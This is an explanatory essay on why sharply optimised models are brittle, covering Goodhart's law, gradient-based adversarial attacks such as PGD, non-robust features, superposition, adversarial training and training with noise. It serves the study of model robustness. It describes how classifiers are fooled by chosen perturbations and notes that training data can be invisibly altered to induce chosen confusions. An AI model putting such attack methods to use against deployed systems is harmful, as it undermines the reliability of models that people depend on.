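# Why sharply tuned models are fragile and exploitable, and whether noise makes them more robust

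## The two claims and the terms they need

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". To train the model, a computer runs it on many examples whose right answers people already know, scores its mistakes with a formula called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer repeats these steps many times. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should reach its answers. Any pattern in the inputs that helps predict the right answer lowers the loss, so training tends to pick it up. Researchers call such patterns features. A cat's ears are a feature, and so is a sofa if most of the cats in the training photographs are on sofas.

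Engineers judge a trained model on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. A regulariser is anything engineers add to training to discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good test score gives little information about how the model will perform under distribution shift. This is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, caused for example by a new camera or a new hospital.

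Two claims about sharply tuned models are often made together. The brittleness claim is that hard optimisation on narrow features makes models brittle and exploitable. A brittle model performs well only while conditions stay close to those it was fitted to. A model is exploitable if someone who studies it and chooses its input can make it fail with little effort. The noise claim is that random noise or an unpredictable environment is a general remedy, because a model cannot be tuned to details that keep changing.

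The noise claim does not follow from the brittleness claim. The brittleness claim can be true even if noise makes only some models more robust, and "noise" refers to several different methods.

### Goodhart's law and its strong version

The brittleness claim resembles an older idea from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote both versions and treat overfitting as an instance of the law. The goal in machine learning is good performance on data nobody has seen yet. Nobody can optimise that directly,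 so engineers optimise the loss on the training examples as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made a harsher claim about continued optimisation of a proxy. At first the proxy and the goal improve together. Then the useful similarity between them runs out, and the goal stalls while the proxy keeps improving. If optimisation goes on, the goal often gets worse in absolute terms, and may end up far worse than if nobody had optimised at all. He called this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law and distinguished it from ordinary overfitting, which requires only that the proxy look better than the goal.

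He illustrates this with a toy experiment in which he fitted three models to the same ten data points, each pairing one input number with one output number. The model with 4 parameters has too few to pass through all ten points, so it gives a smooth approximation. The model with 10 parameters has just enough to pass through them all, but its curve swings to extreme values away from the points. The model with 10,000 parameters passes through all ten and moves smoothly between them. This happens because ten equations in ten unknowns normally have a single solution, which need not be a gentle curve. With 10,000 unknowns there are infinitely many solutions, and standard fitting methods tend to find smooth ones.

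The 10-parameter and 10,000-parameter models both fit their training data perfectly, but only one of them is useless on new data, so a tight fit can't fully explain brittleness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to the same puzzle in modern neural networks, which often do best with far more parameters than would be optimal under classical theory. As parameters are added, error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

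Sohl-Dickstein lists noise as one of several remedies, along with better proxies, penalties, stopping training early, and making the model much smaller or much larger. Engineers add random jitter to a model's inputs, parameters or internal state, and he argues that this unpredictability makes overfitting far harder. In the toy example, if each of the ten inputs shifts a little every time the computer presents it, a curve that swings violently near a point gives badly wrong outputs for the shifted inputs. A flatter curve stays almost as accurate, so training favours it. This is a sound argument about overfitting, but the experiment in the figure varies the number of parameters without adding noise, so it is not evidence for the noise claim. He also applies the idea to exams, admissions and markets, and presents these applications as ideas to try.

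### How general is the strong version?

Sohl-Dickstein calls the worsening of the goal an extremely general phenomenon, but the mathematical results are less general. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the proxy's error. Optimising then amounts to keeping only the candidates with the highest M, and the question is how G changes among them as the selection gets stricter.

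The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. If large errors are much more common than equally large values of the goal, a candidate with a very high score most likely owes it to a large error, and stricter selection mostly collects large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates turns negative. As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, they warn that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal justifies picking only about the top half of the candidates, and that safely picking the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

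Thin-tailed errors do much less harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a goal G and an error ξ that both follow a normal distribution, with the goal varying more than the error. If the variance of G is 4, the variance of ξ is 1 and the two are independent, then the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about 0.8m, so it keeps rising as m rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal in that top group fades to zero as m rises, which makes the proxy a poor guide for ranking the very best candidates against one another.

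In their contrasting example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The expected goal then shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes the shape of the error's tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold m cuts the expected goal to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to training, where the candidates are possible settings of a model's parameters.

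So the strong version can hold under known conditions, but not always. Whether it applies to a given system depends on how heavy the tail of the proxy's error is, which people rarely know. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice.

Tails aren't the only cause of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following an earlier classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind is the statistical effect of an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. The extremal kind is worse, because the proxy may seem to work under weak optimisation and then fail once strong optimisation pushes the system into unfamiliar conditions. The adversarial kind involves another party who exploits the proxy for their own ends. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave that party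 out of their model, and much of the disagreement about noise depends on whether one is present.

### Random change and chosen change

A model can fail because its input changed by chance or because someone chose the change that would do the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a kind of robustness for each case. Average-case robustness is the model's accuracy averaged over chance changes such as blur, snow or sensor noise, weighted roughly by how often each occurs. Worst-case robustness is its accuracy under the most damaging perturbation (a change to the input) within a small size limit. The two can differ greatly in the same model.

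Geometry explains much of the difference. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the image, and the model as a boundary between "cat" and "dog" in that space. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer goes straight toward the boundary. In a space of d dimensions, a random perturbation runs almost entirely parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√d of its length pointing toward it. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that random noise must therefore be about √d times larger than the best chosen perturbation to change the answer, provided the boundary is nearly flat. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, so the factor is nearly 390.

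Even a weak attacker can close most of that gap. Fawzi and colleagues find that an attacker who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about 10 times the minimum, which may still be too small to see.

Small changes to a model's parameters behave similarly. According to *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (2021), the average damage from a random change shrinks with the square of the change's size, because harmful and helpful shifts nearly cancel, while the worst damage shrinks only in proportion to the size. If the changes are ten times smaller, the average damage falls about a hundredfold, but the worst damage falls only tenfold. A model can therefore pass many random tests and still be exploitable.

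The two kinds of robustness are still related. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) presents evidence for this connection, and for the claim that training against chosen perturbations also helps against several kinds of random corruption. This is consistent with the geometry, since moving the boundary further from the data increases the size of both the random and the chosen perturbation needed to cross it. But the factor of √d between them remains, so a model that withstands heavy random noise may still fail under a much smaller chosen perturbation.

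### What a coin flip buys against an opponent

Randomness has a different use when there is an opponent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Suppose the player who wants a match knows the other's rule for choosing. If the rule fixes each move, as "always heads" or "alternate" does, the matching player wins every round. If the rule is to toss a fair coin, the matching player wins only half the rounds on average, because knowing the rule no longer reveals the move.

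*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) turns the game into a small classification problem. Half of the data are at 0 and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. An attacker may move any input by at most 1. One classifier answers +1 only for inputs below −1/2, and another answers +1 only for inputs above 1/2. Each is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack, and on all of it when the attacker knows which classifier is in use. If a coin flip decides which classifier handles each input, the attacker can still cause an error on every +1 example by moving it to 0, but has to guess which way to move the examples at 0 and guesses wrong half the time. The error rate under attack drops from 1 to 3/4.

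Meunier and colleagues show that when nobody interferes with the inputs, the best achievable error is the same with or without randomised classifiers. Randomisation defends against an attacker who chooses inputs by predicting the classifier's answer, and ordinary inputs aren't chosen that way.

Even against an attacker, randomization helps only under certain conditions. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) proves that the error under attack of a random mixture of classifiers equals the average error under attack of its members, minus a quantity called the matching penny gap. The gap is positive only where an attacker could fool different members separately but not all of them with one perturbation. The attacker must also be unable to see or control the random choice of member. Repeated attempts weaken the protection, since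 an attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries.

Theorists have disagreed about how much randomisation helps. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) claims that some randomised classifier outperforms any deterministic one in the worst case. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that the proof concerns a restricted kind of attacker. They prove that with two labels, for any given random mixture, some deterministic classifier does at least as well, though it may not be one of the mixture's members. The small example above is consistent with their result. A rule that ignores the input and always answers −1 is wrong on exactly half the data, and no attack can change its answer, so its error under attack is 1/2, lower than the coin's 3/4. Matching pennies has no equivalent of this rule, because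 every fixed choice loses. There is also a practical reason for caution, since Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that existing methods for building such mixtures proved more vulnerable than their designers first claimed.

### Where the randomness goes

It follows that "add noise" is an incomplete instruction until somebody specifies where.

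Noise in training varies the model's inputs, parameters or internal activity while the computer is still setting the parameters. Once training ends, the model is usually a fixed rule, so an opponent who obtains a copy can predict its output, just as they could predict a player who always chooses heads. Any protection therefore has to come from the parameters that the noisy training produced, for instance from a smoother function, rather than from unpredictability.

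Noise at prediction time is fresh randomness that the system draws for each input and applies to the input, the internal activity or the weights (the parameters of a neural network). An important variant, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It works by averaging, so it does not depend on the noise being unpredictable to an opponent.

Randomness in the environment changes the task itself, such as the friction of a simulated floor, the strategy of a rival player, or the date of an exam. The hope is that a policy that copes with many versions of the task relies on what they have in common. This can help with distribution shift, while jitter around a single version of the task may not help with it at all.

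Environmental randomness also shades into uncertainty about which environment or goal is the real one, and that uncertainty isn't noise. If a thermometer's readings wobble by a degree, averaging many of them removes the wobble, but it doesn't reveal whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding more wobble doesn't help either. When the scale is unknown, it is sensible to keep both possibilities in mind and avoid actions that would be disastrous under either.

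The same goes for proxies. If a scoring rule scores long answers too high, adding random jitter to the scores leaves them too high on average. A system that is uncertain whether the score reflects the goal has at least a reason to distrust very high values. For regressional Goodhart, the textbook method is to use Bayesian statistics to discount each score according to how unreliable the proxy is. *Embedded Agency* points out that the discounted estimate deserves trust only under an assumption called realisability, roughly that the truth is among the possibilities the system considers. Training across a hundred simulated floors has a similar limit if the real floor resembles none of them.

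## Image classifiers that rely on patterns people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues described neural networks that classified ordinary test photographs well but gave wrong answers after changes too small for a person to see. A change made to fool one network often fooled another, even one with a different design and different training photographs.

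The best-known illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy. They added a faint pattern resembling coloured static to a photograph that a network had correctly recognised as a panda. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

To find the pattern, the attack computes a gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value slightly would increase or decrease the network's loss. It then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the loss. Most later work uses a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted size of perturbation.

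Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the effect to linearity. Over short distances a network behaves much like a weighted sum of its inputs, so a hundred thousand tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction add up to a large change. This explains how the attack works, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust. Linearity also does not explain why training gives any weight to such faint patterns.

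### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues answer that the faint patterns are good evidence about the label. They define their terms for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph looks. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.

A feature f is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least some positive number ρ, which means f tends to be positive when the label y is +1 and negative when it is −1. A feature is γ-robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) is at least some positive number γ even when an attacker picks the most damaging permitted perturbation δ for each input x. A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. It helps classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse its relation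 to the label.

The loss in ordinary training depends only on the first quantity. If a non-robust feature predicts the label slightly better than a robust one, training gives the non-robust feature more weight. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which perturbations are permitted, and people choose these, usually so that the perturbed image looks unchanged to them.

### Ten thousand weak features

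A numerical example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this. The model receives 10,001 numbers and must predict a label of +1 or −1. The first number, a strong feature, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. The other 10,000 numbers are weak features. Each has a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1, and varies around that mean independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1.

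One weak feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03 but divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, reducing it to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so if the variation is normal, the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. That is more accurate than the strong feature, so a model trained only for accuracy will rely mainly on the average.

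Now an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Nobody would notice this in any single feature, where the ordinary variation is 1. But all the shifts point the same way, so the average also moves by 0.06. Its mean becomes −0.03, and its accuracy drops to 0.13%.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction of each 0.06 shift. The shifts nearly cancel, and the average typically moves by only 0.06/100 = 0.0006. Accuracy falls from 99.865% to 99.863%.

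| What the model uses | Accuracy, no change | Each weak feature moved 0.06 against the label | Each weak feature moved 0.06 in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% |
| Best combination of both | 99.95% | under 1% | 99.95% |

The best combination of strong and weak features also fails, because the average of the weak features outweighs the strong one. Only a model that uses none of the weak features is safe, and its ordinary accuracy is almost five percentage points lower.

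Random shifts would have to be about 2.8 each, some 47 times the size of the attacker's, to bring the average's accuracy down to 84%. However large they get, they never push accuracy below the 50% of pure guessing. This is because random shifts only blur the evidence, whereas the attacker's shifts reverse it.

### Two rebuilt training sets

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features by rebuilding training sets. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers, which they scaled to between 0 and 1. They measured a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by less than 0.01.

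In their first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They began with a classifier trained on images perturbed to fool it, a method called adversarial training. Such a classifier should depend mostly on robust features. For every training photograph, say of a ship, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted it in 1,000 small steps until the activity in the classifier's last internal layer matched its activity for the ship. They labeled the result "ship". Any feature that the classifier did not use came from the random photograph, so it had no systematic connection with the label.

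They then trained a new classifier on this "robustified" set with ordinary training and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they used the same steps to build another set from a classifier that had not been adversarially trained.

| How they trained the classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy under attack, length 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
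| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The classifier in the third row was trained without any attacks, yet it withstood almost half of the smaller perturbations. Longer attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered its robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The control did not withstand the perturbations as well, so the rebuilding procedure alone can't explain the gain. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the training data.

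The robustness carried over only partly. Against perturbations of length 0.25, a classifier of this kind scored 77.33% on the rebuilt images it was trained on, 62.49% on new rebuilt images and 48.27% on the original test images. Some of the loss comes from overfitting, and some from distribution shift between rebuilt and real photographs.

The second experiment did the reverse and left only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and chose a random target label for each training image. They then perturbed the image, within a length of 0.5, until the classifier gave the target label, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "ship" and trucks labelled "frog". A new classifier trained on this set gave the correct label for 63.3% of the original test images, where guessing would get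 10%.

With random target labels, the perturbations might also have added faint traces of robust features, and the classifier might have learned from those. A second version therefore perturbed every image toward the next class in the list and labeled it as that class. The visible content of each image was now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that learned from it would call every bird a cat. The new classifier still gave the correct label for 43.7% of the original test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained classifier instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

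So the perturbations contained real evidence about the classes, and overfitting can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. The result also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained separately on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature in one network tends to reverse it in another. In a comparison of five network designs, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the set of images that looked mislabelled.

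Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a classifier on the set with random target labels and tested it on images in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, it should have scored 10%. It scored 21% to 23% on images rebuilt with adversarially trained classifiers. In the stricter version with shifted labels, it scored only 11% to 14%, so the overlap is real, but this test doesn't establish how large it is.

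### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Some adversarial examples carry no such evidence. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, noted that when PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", it may well make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To find perturbations without this kind of content, he trained ten more classifiers of the same design as the one under attack, each from a different random starting point. He then searched for perturbations that fooled the first classifier while the other ten still gave the right answer.

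The search succeeded. Ordinary PGD examples and Nakkiran's both fooled their original target in more than 99% of cases, but against a freshly trained network, the PGD examples produced the intended wrong label 82.5% of the time and Nakkiran's only 1.7%. When he repeated the experiment with shifted labels, a classifier trained on his perturbed images gave the correct label for 2.8% of test images and the shifted label for 70.8%, so it had learned from the visible content and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

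Nakkiran also built a task that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, apart from a little random pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a standard network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including mislabeled ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

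This brittleness comes from overfitting, as in Sohl-Dickstein's ten-parameter curve. To fit a white image labelled "black", the network has to change its output sharply between that image and its nearly identical neighbours. Without the pixel noise, the mislabelled images would be exact copies of correctly labelled ones, and no network could fit both. Random variation that stays fixed in the training set can therefore give a model more detail to overfit.

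In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept the result and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis is that adversarial examples won't disappear as engineers fix bugs in their models, and it holds as long as some of these examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new classifier learned nothing.

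The reply holds up, though the strength of the effect depends on the set-up. With ordinary PGD and shifted labels, Ilyas and colleagues reported 43.7% accuracy on the correct labels, Nakkiran reported 33.2%, and Springer and colleagues reported 21.9%. When Nakkiran limited the largest change to any one pixel value instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change, the classifier gave the shifted label more often than the correct one (40.4% against 23.7%). In that version, the non-robust evidence was present but weaker than the visible evidence.

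He also objects to the definition of non-robust features. He argues that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on inputs that never occur, so every dataset has non-robust features by that definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition is looser than the idea behind it, and rely on their experiments as evidence.

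Nakkiran also points out that an attacker can therefore make a classifier confuse classes in a chosen pattern by invisibly changing its training data, without altering the labels.

### Superposition: too many features in too little space

A newer explanation attributes the weakness to how a network stores its features. At each layer a network holds a list of numbers, and researchers often picture a feature as a direction in the space those numbers span. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores 100 features there, some must overlap, so activating one also activates others slightly. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and they call the unwanted activation interference.

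Superposition works well on ordinary inputs because only a few features are present at a time. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary image that contains three of them at full strength adds 0.3 to the reading of the target, and the network can learn to ignore readings that low. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the target feature were fully present. As with the ten thousand weak features, the attack adds up many small effects that rarely all push in the same direction by chance.

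Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their small networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension. Critics replied that this was only a correlation, since a network that has to learn more features gives an attacker more of them to manipulate, whether or not they overlap.

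They also distrusted the measure of superposition, which is the sum of a layer's squared weights divided by its number of neurons. In many networks, doubling the weights quadruples this figure without changing any classification. A defender of the work answered that the scale of the weights is meaningful in the toy networks, because they use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct their input, but agreed that the measure doesn't apply to other models.

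The critics thought the most important objection concerned network shape. If narrow layers force features to overlap, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones of the same size and accuracy, but a 2022 study had found the opposite. Defenders doubted that deep, narrow networks have more of this overlap, called superposition, because two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features might have about the same amount in total.

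Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went beyond correlation by changing superposition and measuring the effect on robustness. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks pack rare features more densely, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appears. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to a perturbation one-tenth the size of the input rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features lined up in opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse effect by making networks more robust through adversarial training, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In the example they examined closely, features interfered about twice as much in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

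Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. For each version they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The rebuilding was more accurate for more robust classifiers, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

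This evidence does not distinguish between the two accounts. Changing how often features appear also changes the data, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend they saw. And if adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition falls. Gorton and Lewis say they can't measure how much of the vulnerability in real classifiers comes from superposition.

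In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) directly controlled how much space the network had. In their artificial task, each input number is a piece of evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The correct label can be recomputed after any perturbation, so it is always clear whether an attack succeeded. The network has to pass its information through a narrow layer. When that layer had one dimension for every class, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had only a third as many dimensions as classes, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

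They also varied which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were unrelated, networks arranged their features differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

In image classifiers, they measured whether overlap could predict an attack's side effects. For example, a perturbation that turns "truck" into "car" also shifts the scores for "horse" or "ship". For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer before the final one and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional layer. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that is commonly used to reduce overfitting, can have a similar effect to narrowing the layer and create the crowding that attacks exploit. Strengthening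 it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how many succeed. Attacks also worked on the classifiers with ten dimensions, where overlap in the final layer explained little. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it. The example with ten thousand weak features shows that it isn't necessary, because a model that only averages its inputs fails without storing anything in superposition.

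### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training is the main defence, and it changes the goal of training itself. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over training examples x with labels y. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

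The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on each example. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed examples. In practice the computer alternates between the two, running PGD on a batch of images and then updating the parameters. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps per update, so each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

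With the ten thousand weak features, the inner search would find the shift of 0.06 against the label. Relying on their average would then raise the loss, so the outer step would cut their weight until only the strong feature counts. Ilyas and colleagues note that random noise in training should also weaken non-robust features more than robust ones. However, random shifts of 0.06 would barely change this average.

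The method requires someone to decide in advance which perturbations count, and it lowers ordinary accuracy, by about 4.4 points in the CIFAR-10 results of Ilyas and colleagues. Springer and colleagues saw larger drops, from 94.1% to 86.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.8% to 82.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The same tension appears among classifiers without adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, going from 60% to 80% accuracy cuts the change per pixel needed to fool a classifier by about two-thirds. One suggested reason is that a model must react to small details to tell similar dog breeds apart, and an attacker can alter those details with a small perturbation.

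The trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task that some classifier solves with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds one that is both accurate and robust. More data may also help. In a theoretical model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the input's dimension.

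RobustBench, the standard leaderboard in this field, was set up because it had become unclear which defences worked among those in more than 2,000 papers on robustness. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, only some of which have full access to the model's parameters. In its main CIFAR-10 test, an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of results on this test, ranks a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues first, with a robust accuracy of 71.1%, though newer models may have passed it. An older table, reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, lists the leading 2023 model with 93.27% accuracy on ordinary images, 71.07% under attack, and 50 million extra synthetic images used in training. Ten years after researchers discovered adversarial examples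 in neural networks, attacks still raised that model's error rate on small photographs from about 7% to 29%.

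## Image models trained with random noise

Adding random noise to each training image, drawn afresh each time the image is used, is an alternative to adversarial training that takes much less computation. Engineers usually use Gaussian noise, in which the change to each pixel value follows a bell curve centred on zero. By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that this could improve a network's performance on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out how the noise affects the fitted model, and his result also helps explain why it protects so poorly against an attacker.

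### What input noise penalises

Take a model with one output y(x), and let t be the correct output for the input x. Training minimises the squared error:

E = average of ½(y(x) − t)²

Now add a random vector ξ to the input. Each of its components ξᵢ has mean 0 and variance η², and the components are uncorrelated. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output from the slope and curvature of the function at x:

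y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The next step is to put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, because the noise has mean zero. Products of two different components also average to zero, because they are uncorrelated. Only the squares ξᵢ² remain, and their average is η²:

error with noise ≈ E + (η²/2) × average of Σᵢ [ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ² ]

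Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second-derivative term, but this makes no difference because the term drops out. It contains the model's error, y − t. The squared error is lowest when y(x) equals the average of t for that x, and small noise moves the best solution away from this average only by an amount of order η². At the best solution, y − t therefore averages to something of order η². The term already has a factor of η² in front, so it is of order η⁴, which is negligible. Individual errors can still be large, provided they cancel on average at each x. This leaves:

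error with noise ≈ E + (η²/2) × average of Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

Training with a little input noise therefore gives the same model as training without noise but with a penalty on the squared slope of the output. The penalty is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, an older method for keeping fitted functions smooth.

The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data, and a model flexible enough to come close to the average target at every input. Image experiments often use noise too large for the expansion to be accurate, so the result predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

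Most classifiers minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability they give to the correct label. Bishop finds a similar penalty for this loss. For a standard two-class output, the penalty equals y(1 − y) times the squared slope of the score that the model converts into the probability y. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when the model gives each class a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%, so a steep score adds little to the penalty when the classifier is confident.

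### Noise selects features by size

A linear model with one input shows which features this penalty removes. Suppose a feature equals a when the label is +1 and −a when it is −1, so it always matches the label. The model multiplies it by a weight w. Without noise the best weight is 1/a, which makes the output exactly right. With noise the average error is ½(wa − 1)² + ½η²w², which is lowest at

w = a/(a² + η²)

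The feature then contributes wa = a²/(a² + η²) to an output that should be 1. This holds for any amount of noise, because a linear model has no curvature for the expansion to miss. With η = 0.1 the results are:

| Size of the feature (a) | Weight without noise | Weight with noise | Influence it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |

Because the faint feature in the last row has a weight of 100, an attacker can change the output from +1 to −1 by shifting that input by 0.02. Training with noise reduces the weight so much that the same shift changes the output by only 0.02.

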